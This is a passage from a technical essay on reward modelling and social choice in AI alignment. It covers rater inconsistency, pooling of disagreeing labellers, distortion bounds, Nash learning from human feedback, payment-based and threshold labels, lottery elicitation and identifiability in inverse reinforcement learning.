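When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not simply noise that averages out. Part of the association could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

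Many comparisons reveal stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer might reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. That would be wrong if she picks whichever reply appears first and A appears first 75% of the time. It would also be wrong if she has no view and clicks at random, though the frequency would then usually be close to 50%. In both cases, collecting more labels would give a precise frequency, but it would describe how the developer asked the question rather than what she wants.

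### Whether getting what one prefers makes one better off

Even a developer who knew a person's stable preferences would need a reason to treat them as that person's welfare ordering. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice, without relying on an underlying objective. Rubinstein and Salant object that economists who make welfare judgements are interested in people's well-being, which choices may not express. They describe a manager who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer would wrongly conclude that the manager thinks the chosen candidate is better. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* also distinguishes preferences, which it treats as a person's overall judgements about her options, from the choices they help to explain.

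Identifying those judgements still wouldn't settle what is good for her. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her preference ranking would be the same either way. The usual remedy is to count only fully informed preferences, but Thoma gives an example of a problem with this. If Jill already knew all publicly available information, she might not want to read or learn anything, but that wouldn't show whether learning is good for her now. A defender could reply that the informed Jill should say what she wants for her actual, uninformed self. That avoids the problem with reading, but it relies on advice from someone who knows far more than Jill does, and no label the actual Jill gives can show what that advice would be.

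Thoma notes that one might also defer to people's preferences out of respect for their autonomy, or because institutions should stay neutral between different ideas of a good life. Neither reason depends on a theory of well-being, so an assistant could have good reason to follow Jill's wishes even when they are bad for her. Her feedback would then be useful for deciding what the assistant should do, but her welfare ordering might remain unknown.

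If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, feedback from better-informed raters could reflect welfare more accurately. On other views of welfare, even complete knowledge of someone's preferences is only evidence about her welfare, and more preference data cannot show how reliable that evidence is.

### Gaps that more information would not fill

A fully informed and thoughtful person may also find that neither of two options is better. This can happen when the options serve values that share no common scale, which philosophers call incommensurable values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise utility functions for leaving out this possibility, since giving each option a number means that either one ranks higher or the two are equal.

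Philosophers distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones by making a small improvement to one of them. Suppose Jill is choosing between a career in nursing and one in music, and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, slightly higher pay would make nursing better. But she may still judge neither to be better after the raise. If she is right, the original careers were not equally good, and her ranking really is incomplete. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but she doesn't know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case.

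The same test applies to replies, such as a candid reply and a comforting one to a grieving user. Suppose labellers choose each reply half the time, but prefer a slightly clearer version of the candid reply to the original 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the clearer version will also beat the comforting reply 95% of the time. If it wins only slightly more than half of those comparisons, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results.

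This pattern could come from incommensurable values, but it could also arise because people easily notice a small improvement when two replies are otherwise the same and overlook it when the replies have little in common. If so, the clearer version would be slightly better than the comforting reply, and with enough labels we would see people choose it slightly but reliably more often. Even that would not refute incommensurability, because people who have to choose between incommensurable options must still pick one, and a little extra clarity may decide which.

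## Pooling feedback from people who disagree

So far the principal has been one person, but developers usually train a single assistant for many people, using labels from people who disagree. A developer who knew exactly what Jill and Omar each preferred would still have to decide which reply is better for the two of them together.

Suppose 60% of a population prefer reply A, 40% prefer reply B, and everyone always picks the reply they prefer. Each person who prefers A would gain one unit of utility from getting A instead of B. The table shows two populations that differ only in how much each of the other 40% would gain from B instead of A.

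| Population | Gain from A to each of the 60% | Gain from B to each of the 40% | Labels for A | Better reply on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 1 | 1 | 60% | A, by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Strong minority | 1 | 10 | 60% | B, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 |

More labels would measure the 60% more precisely, but the developer would never learn which population gave the labels. The same problem came up with the medical fix and the two gains in style, except that the trade-off there was between prompts for one person, and here it is between people.

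### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The averages in the table make sense only if a unit of utility means the same for everyone, and choices don't supply a common unit. Multiplying all of Omar's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, but it makes him count ten times as much in the average. The two rows could describe the same people with their utilities measured in different units.

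The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem to justify adding up utilities when training AI systems. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Omar's utilities and halving his weight doesn't change any group decision, so someone has to judge how much a gain to Omar counts against a gain to Jill.

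Labellers' mistakes put their preferences on a common scale only under an assumption about how noisy each labeller is. If everyone chose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same amount of noise, A would win 55% of comparisons in the equal-strength population and 44% in the other, because the minority with strong preferences would hardly ever choose by mistake. The developer could then tell the two populations apart. But assuming equal noise treats people who are equally consistent as people who care equally. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each labeller her own reliability, a number that multiplies the difference in reward. Suppose Jill picks A over B 73% of the time and Omar picks B over A 95% of the time. These frequencies depend only on the product of strength and reliability, so Omar's preference may be three times as strong as Jill's, or he may be three times as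 reliable.

### Rankings that everyone shares

Without a common scale, we can still make Pareto judgements, which rank A above B if A is better for someone and worse for nobody. These judgements don't rank two options when people disagree about which is better, so the group's ranking is incomplete, like empirical domination between allocations of goods. If all but one of a million users preferred the same reply, the one dissenter would leave the two replies unranked.

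Pooled data can hide even rankings everyone shares, because developers often don't use information about who gave which label. Suppose people compare A with B, B with C, A with D, and D with C without mistakes, but nobody compares A with C.

| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank | A over B | B over C | A over D | D over C | A over C (not asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
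| United on A and C | D, A, B, C | B, A, D, C | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Divided on A and C | A, B, D, C | B, D, C, A | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the united population, half the people chose A over B and B over C, and the other half chose A over D and D over C. If the developer keeps each person's answers together, they are enough to show that A is better than C for everyone. If the developer pools the answers, the percentages are the same as in a population where half prefer C to A.

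Asking people to compare A and C directly doesn't always help, because a win rate of 73% could mean either that everyone mildly prefers the same option or that about 73% of people firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other.

Training can also reverse a preference that the labels show to be unanimous. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what voting theory implies for AI training, reports a theorem about reward models that score replies by a weighted sum of fixed features. For many ways of fitting the weights, including the usual Bradley-Terry method, there are populations in which everyone prefers one reply to another but the fitted model ranks the other higher. This happens because the same weights have to fit every comparison. As a crude example, suppose length is the only feature and labellers prefer the shorter reply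 in most pairs. The model will then score shorter replies higher, even in a pair where everyone prefers the longer one.

### How a reward model settles disagreement

A reward model gives every reply a score, so it ranks even the pairs that a Pareto judgement leaves open. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the model can give each reply any score and the data are unlimited, it ranks replies by Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the probability that it beats another reply drawn at random from those that labellers compare.

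This makes the ranking of A and B depend on which other replies are in the data. Suppose the developer adds C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The 60% rank the replies A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C gives B the highest score, though A would have won without C and nobody has changed her mind about A and B. Some developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks replies by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and A comes first with two. B is the better choice for the strong-minority population and A for the equal-strength one, but neither procedure can determine which population produced the labels.

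### How much welfare pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far a policy learned from pooled labels can fall short of the best one. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in her utilities multiplied by a number $\eta$ that is the same for everyone. A larger $\eta$ means fewer mistakes.

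Write $P$ for the pooled data, meaning how often each reply beats each other reply. Many lists of people's utilities could have produced $P$, and $\mathcal{U}(P)$ is the set of all of them. For one such list $u$, write $W_u(\pi)$ for the average utility that people get from policy $\pi$. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the definition, the distortion of $\pi$ is

$$\text{Dist}(\pi; P) = \sup_{u \in \mathcal{U}(P)} \frac{\max_{\pi'} W_u(\pi')}{W_u(\pi)}.$$

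The numerator is the average utility of the best policy $\pi'$ if $u$ is the true list, and "sup" takes the worst case over all the lists that fit. A distortion of 1 means $\pi$ is the best policy whichever list is true. A distortion of 2 means $\pi$ may deliver only half of the achievable welfare.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

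$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

The following example, with $\eta = 5$, illustrates their proof. There are 100 possible replies. A fifth of the people get a utility of 1 from reply A and 0 from each of the others. The remaining four fifths get 0 from A and about 0.1 from each of the others. When comparing A with another reply, people in the minority pick the one they prefer 99% of the time, and people in the majority do so 62% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but its rate is only four times as far above 50%. Since the majority is four times as large, the two groups cancel out. Every reply, including A, wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the data can't show which reply is A. A has an average utility of 0.2, but a developer who has to guess will almost certainly pick a reply with an average utility of about 0.08.

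Pooling gives strong preferences too little weight because the logistic curve relating a reply's advantage to its chance of being picked flattens out. If that chance rose linearly with the advantage, a preference ten times as strong would count ten times as much, and the pooled frequencies would reveal the average advantage. Halpern and colleagues report that for any other curve, two populations can produce the same frequencies but differ in average welfare.

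### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose replies people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can choose replies at random. For example, if people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, the policy gives each reply a third of the time.

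Gölz and colleagues' proof of the guarantee is short. For any two utilities $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(a - b)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,(L a - \ell b), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\eta}.$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability for a difference of $t$. $L$ is the slope of this logistic curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Let $a$ be a person's utility from a reply by the Nash policy $\pi$, and $b$ her utility from a reply by the best policy $\pi^*$. Now average both sides over all people and replies. The left side can't be negative, because $\pi$ wins at least half the time against any policy, including $\pi^*$. Therefore

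$$0 \le L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi^*), \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)} \le \frac{L}{\ell},$$

and $L/\ell$ is exactly the lower bound that no method can beat.

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a reply that is better by a full unit | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit on the worst case for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
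| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because their mistakes then reveal less about how much they care. When people make many mistakes, neither method can lose much.

The last column applies only when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\eta$, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the comparisons involve a reply C that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the rarely compared A and B in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the assistant from giving C, so it has to choose between A and B.

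*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, returns to this result. They examine the mismatch between the replies that labellers compare and those the starting model gives, and analyse a version of training that clips the rewards. In their title, they call standard training "a decent utilitarian aligner". A developer can reduce the mismatch by having people compare replies that the model tends to write, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how much distortion would remain if the compared replies matched the model's exactly.

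### Several answers from each person

Keeping each person's answers together can distinguish populations with the same pooled frequencies. Suppose the fifth who strongly prefer A and the four fifths who mildly prefer another reply, B, each compare the two three times, and each person's mistakes are independent. The minority pick A nearly every time, while the majority often pick A by mistake, so 24% of people pick A all three times and only 19% pick B all three times. If the minority strongly preferred B and the majority mildly preferred A, these figures would be reversed. Two answers per person would not be enough, because in both populations the share picking A twice would equal the share picking B twice. In practice, people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make the extra answers less informative.

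Extra answers from each person help only if the training method uses the links between those answers. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to a wide class of methods, including standard training and Nash learning, however many comparisons each person makes. If one reply loses a majority vote against every other reply, these methods give it no more often than a random choice among all replies would. In a slightly altered version of the example, A loses all of these votes but is still the best reply on average.

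Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) get a more favourable result from a different model in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and one comparison per person is enough to maximise average utility. This doesn't contradict the 60/40 example, because the model assumes a common scale by giving everyone's list of weights the same overall size. Nobody can care ten times as much as others about everything. A person can care more about one feature only by caring less about the rest, and comparisons of many different replies reveal this trade-off.

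Two comparisons per person are enough in this model to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer needs that distribution if they care about more than average utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities, a criterion called Nash welfare, favours the equal reply. With one comparison per person, the developer can't apply this criterion, because an indifferent population and one split between two strong preferences would both choose each reply 50% of the time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, find the same limitation when people choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

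The form of the question also affects what feedback can reveal. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like one reply also tend to like another, but that asking for the best of three replies can. A forced choice between two replies may also hide that some people consider them equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota) distinguishes these hidden ties from lasting disagreement and passing noise, and proves that anonymous two-way labels identify the overall balance between the replies.

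Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find that even minimal information about who gave each label improves training. With full feedback from each type of user, training can learn the policy with the highest average reward.

### Different replies for different people

Some disagreements stop mattering if the assistant can treat people differently. Suppose half of the users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that ignores who is asking gives an average utility of 0.5, but an assistant that knows which group each user is in can give everyone 1.

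*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this setting. The developer lists groups of users in advance, and the groups may overlap. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that approaches the best general guarantee within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. But if group membership is unrelated to preferences, the general guarantee can't be improved.

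A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both figures depend on treating the ratings as utilities, which assumes that one person's high rating means as much as another's.

### Pooling as a choice of weights

Personalised replies can't resolve a disagreement about a decision that affects everyone, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues study such decisions, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the system will face the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled, anonymous labels has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and following her choice.

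In the 60/40 example, such a model would choose A 60% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, this would raise average utility by 0.02 in the equal-strength population and lower it by 0.34 in the population with the strong minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a randomly chosen person decide has no worst-case guarantee. Gölz and colleagues obtain more reassuring bounds partly because they cap everyone's utility at 1, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues allow preferences of any strength.

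The worst case may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI replies. In all four, letting randomly chosen people decide lost only a limited part of the achievable average welfare. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which option was better and differed in how strongly they felt. These results, and the small distortions when people make many mistakes, are good reason to think pooling is a tolerable approximation where disagreement is mild.

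However, a policy that does well on average can still leave some people worse off. Among the 2,387 people in the data on AI replies, training on pooled feedback left some worse off than random answers would have. The policy that maximised average utility did too, so better estimates of the average wouldn't prevent this. Wojtowicz and colleagues can rule out such losses by setting a minimum for each person's welfare, though this lowers the average somewhat.

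Those measurements also depend on the scale used to compare people's utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's utilities by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that person's choices, so someone who chooses more consistently is treated as caring more. A small loss on this scale shows that pooling comes close to maximising a particular weighted sum of utilities, but not that the weights are fair. The bounds therefore don't refute the objection that pooling hides a value judgement.

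Recruitment also gives people different weights. In pooled data, someone who labels 500 pairs has 500 times the influence of someone who labels one, and people who label nothing have none. Liu and colleagues discuss choosing reliable labellers as a way to learn more from a limited budget, but this also gives careful people more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that anonymous training already sets such weights, because they depend on who enters the labelling pool.

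Pooling may also discard replies that many people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts. Three people judged three replies to each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, more than one reply was acceptable to at least two of the three people, but picking a single winner would keep only one. For example, a reply about the date of independence could give 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

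The 79% is weaker evidence of shared but competing viewpoints than it looks. People accepted 65% of the replies overall, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The finding also partly supports pooling, because choosing one winner does less harm when most people find several replies acceptable.

A developer can make the weights explicit when deciding whom to consult. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI system to predict the rest, with less accurate predictions for some people than for others. They prove that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave a group poorly represented, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum.

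Their method instead gives priority to people whose preferences the AI system predicts badly and to any group the developer chooses. In experiments with synthetic preferences, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on the true labels. The developer sets the strength of both priorities. In one setting they tested, correcting an equally large error counts about four times as much for someone with an accuracy score of 0.6 as for someone with a score of 0.9. That setting also doubles the weight of people in the chosen group.

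## Evidence that narrows the set of possible preferences

Much of the ambiguity discussed so far comes from the question that labellers answer. A labeller who says only which of two replies is better doesn't reveal how much better it is, whether either reply is any good, or what risks she would take to get the better one. A developer can ask about these directly or look for evidence in people's behaviour. Each kind of evidence removes a particular ambiguity but needs an assumption that plain comparisons don't.

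### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum proved that knowing only which replies people prefer isn't always enough to pick the best model. They also asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Above that amount, a labeller would rather keep the money and accept the worse reply. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only picking a reply.

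Payments put improvements to different prompts on one scale, so $100 for the medical fix would outweigh 20 cents for each of the two gains in style. The training method fits differences in reward to the payments. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method selects a most preferred model if the payments cover every pair of replies and utility is quasilinear, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

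That assumption is reasonable for small amounts but not for large ones. Suppose a labeller has $1,000 and her utility is the natural logarithm of the money she has, so each extra dollar matters less as she gets richer.

| Value of the improvement to her | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10 |
| 0.02 | $20 |
| 1 | $632 |
| 5 | $993 |

Doubling a small improvement almost exactly doubles what she would pay for it. The last improvement is worth 500 times as much as the first, but she would pay only about 100 times as much for it. Payments would therefore understate the most serious errors, which developers most need to weigh correctly, though they would still rank the improvements in the right order.

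Rich people can also pay more for everything. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. If Omar's payments are always ten times Jill's, the two then count equally. This removes the effect of wealth, but it would also remove a real difference if Omar cared ten times as much.

The labellers never had to pay the amounts they named, though Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. Doubling every amount would do no harm, because the overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which model is best, but exaggerating more on some topics than on others would. Labellers might, for instance, name high prices for medical accuracy because that seems responsible. They were also judging replies to other people's questions, and what they would pay for better advice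 about a stranger's mole may be far from what the advice is worth to the stranger.

### How well payments worked

The extremes in the data look sensible. One of the most valuable improvements replaced the reply "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error, with a proper answer about data structures. One of the least valuable replaced an accurate description of the nuclear family with a more formal one. But the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

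Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the payments and another on the order alone, and tested how well each model's reward differences predicted new payments. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because only that model was trained to minimise the same kind of error. The result shows that payments contain information a Bradley-Terry model doesn't recover from order, but it doesn't show that payments measure welfare.

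In a better test, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to judge whole models. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which she preferred overall. Training on her payments favoured the model she preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training only on the order of her preferences. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on order did so 33% of the time. This supports the assumption that values on separate prompts add up to a judgement of the whole model, at least for three prompts. But the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the difference may look larger than it is.

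The gains were less clear when they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real payments.

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply that labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the replies differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the replies differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
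| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is what one would expect if payments shift training from style towards substance. But most of these figures are close to chance, and they depend heavily on the training settings. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figures in the first row became 50% and 65%, and with a stronger penalty both were 34%. In a simulation, a model trained on exact reward differences earned 50% more reward than one trained on order. Strength of preference is therefore very useful when a developer can measure it accurately, but it is still unclear how accurately people can report it.

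### Cheaper signals of strength

Some datasets ask labellers whether a reply is slightly, moderately or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a method that uses the data to learn where labellers draw the lines between these grades. The method predicted the grade of new comparisons to within one level about 85% of the time. Grades avoid the problems with money, but they put prompts on a common scale only if "slightly better" means the same for medical advice as for a birthday message.

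The time a labeller takes is another possible signal, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It ranks them only within a group, such as one labeller's answers, so that a slow reader doesn't look indifferent to everything. In tests with simulated people, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data.

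Ranking the gaps in utility between replies adds information that ranking the replies doesn't. If Jill prefers reply B to reply C more strongly than she prefers reply A to reply B, then B's utility is above one half on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Comparing gaps among many replies narrows the set of possible utility functions further, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that under some assumptions it determines the whole function except for its zero point and unit.

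Speed can also reflect how easy a difference is to see. A labeller spots a spelling mistake at once but may need a minute to notice a wrong dose, so ranking by response time could make the spelling correction look more important. The method allows developers to group comparisons by difficulty as well as by labeller, but comparing strength only within groups doesn't show how preferences in different groups compare in importance. For real language data, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between labellers instead of response time. But nearly everyone would prefer both corrections, so agreement may not show which one matters more either.

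### Labels for acceptable and good replies

Comparisons don't show whether the winning reply was any good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add labels that do, in order to solve a problem with reward models that represent disagreement. Instead of a single score, these models give each reply an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, which is larger when people's opinions of the reply vary more. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the probability that A beats B is

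$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same number changes none of these probabilities. A gap of 1 with spreads of 1 and a gap of 10 with spreads of 10 both imply that the better reply wins 76% of the time. If the number is the same for every prompt, the ranking of models by average reward doesn't change either. But when labellers compare only replies to the same prompt, the number can differ between prompts without changing the probabilities, so the comparisons don't show how much a gap on one prompt matters relative to a gap on another. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this only by assuming the same noise on every prompt.

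Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two extra labels for each reply, which record whether its quality reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. We can think of these as "acceptable" and "good". If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of people who say yes to each, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the numbers for which $\Phi(z_1) = q_1$ and $\Phi(z_2) = q_2$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

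There are two equations for the two unknowns, so the shares determine both. For example, put the thresholds at 0 and 1.

| Reply | Call it acceptable | Call it good | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

In a direct comparison, each reply would win half the time. The extra labels show that 16% of people find A unacceptable but only 2% find B unacceptable, which matters to a developer who wants to avoid very bad replies. The solution assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution and that "acceptable" marks the same level of quality for every person and prompt. If labellers are more lenient about poems than about medical advice, rewards estimated from the thresholds will reflect that difference.

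In the experiments, the extra labels came from other AI systems, not people. Fang and colleagues scored replies with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then set the thresholds so that fixed shares of the replies fell below and above them. With one training dataset, adding the labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Half of the extra labels gave most of the benefit. On a second benchmark, however, a standard reward model trained on that dataset scored 59.3%, while one of the versions with extra labels scored 58.2%.

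These results don't separate the effect of better identification from that of the new information the AI judges supplied. A judge that already knows which replies are good could improve a reward model even if there were no ambiguity to resolve. And the scale that such labels fix is the judge's, which may differ from that of the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

### Choices between lotteries

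As Jill's choices between gambles showed, a person's choices between lotteries reveal how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, without their having to put a number on it. This follows from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies if the person's choices satisfy a few axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) both set out the theorem.

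The method needs few questions if people answer without error. Suppose a developer wants to find the utility of reply B on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The developer can first offer Jill a choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If she takes B, its utility is at least 0.5, and the next lottery can offer a 75% chance of A. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to less than a thousandth of the scale. A single lottery can also settle a question that comparisons leave open. The estimate of B's utility falls on one side of 0.74 if the noise in Jill's earlier answers is assumed to be logistic, and on the other if it is assumed to be normal. Offering her a choice between B for certain and a 74% chance of A, with C otherwise, would show which side is right without any assumption about that noise.

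Lotteries can show the relative importance of different prompts only if they compare outcomes across those prompts. A developer could ask whether a labeller would rather have a guaranteed improvement in a birthday message or a small chance of correcting the medical reply. If the improvements are worth 0.2 and 100 to her, she is indifferent when the chance is 1 in 500. Few people have a clear sense of such a small probability, so the developer might need to measure the gap in steps, using several improvements of intermediate value.

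People's choices between lotteries often violate the axioms. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with questions about a smaller and a larger money prize.

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The smaller prize for certain | An 80% chance of the larger prize |
| 2 | A 25% chance of the smaller prize | A 20% chance of the larger prize |

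The second question divides both probabilities in the first by four, which should not change a person's choice under expected utility theory. Yet many people choose the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second, a pattern related to a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and the larger prize a utility of 1, the first choice implies that the smaller prize has a utility of at least 0.8, and the second implies that it has a utility of at most 0.8. An analyst who used only one of these questions would get a clear answer, but it would depend on which question they used.

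Ellis and Huang gave each person four chances to show a reversal of this kind, in either direction, and 75% of people showed at least one. Some of these reversals were probably mistakes, since about 47% of people would show at least one even if everyone followed expected utility theory except for a 10% chance of error in each choice. A simple expected utility model fitted to each person's choices still predicted 75% of her later ones, and a theory designed to accommodate Allais's paradox did about as well. Lotteries can therefore give a usable estimate of someone's utilities, but the estimate may depend on whether the questions involve certainty, and the axioms don't determine which estimate better reflects her welfare.

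### Watching people in more than one environment

A developer can also learn from what people do when circumstances change. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually starts with behaviour in a single environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly what this leaves undetermined when people favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, with a known amount of noise. A situation with $k$ possible actions has $k$ unknown rewards, but the action frequencies must add up to one, so they provide only $k - 1$ independent facts. This leaves one number undetermined for each situation, which is the value of being in that situation, including everything that may follow.

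A second environment can supply the missing facts. Take the taxi driver whose shortcut led to an early arrival or a traffic jam with equal probability. Suppose that the driver cares only about these outcomes, that the main road is worth 1, and that the driver chooses between the two routes according to the Bradley-Terry model. In the first city, the driver takes the shortcut 88% of the time, which implies that it is worth 3 on average. In another city, where the shortcut leads to an early arrival only 30% of the time, the driver takes it 31% of the time, which implies that it is worth 0.2. With $e$ for the reward of arriving early and $j$ for that of a jam,

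$$0.5e + 0.5j = 3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3e + 0.7j = 0.2.$$

The only solution is $e = 10$ and $j = -4$. In the first city alone, the opposite rewards would have fitted just as well.

Even a driver who never errs would reveal something about their rewards by moving to a second city. With the true rewards, the shortcut there is worth 0.2 and the driver takes the main road. With the opposite rewards, the shortcut would be worth 5.8 and the driver would take it. One observed trip therefore rules out the opposite rewards, though it doesn't determine the exact reward values.

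Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a set of environments is different enough. More feedback from one environment can't always make up for the lack of a second. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one identifies a reward that works in both, while unlimited feedback in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

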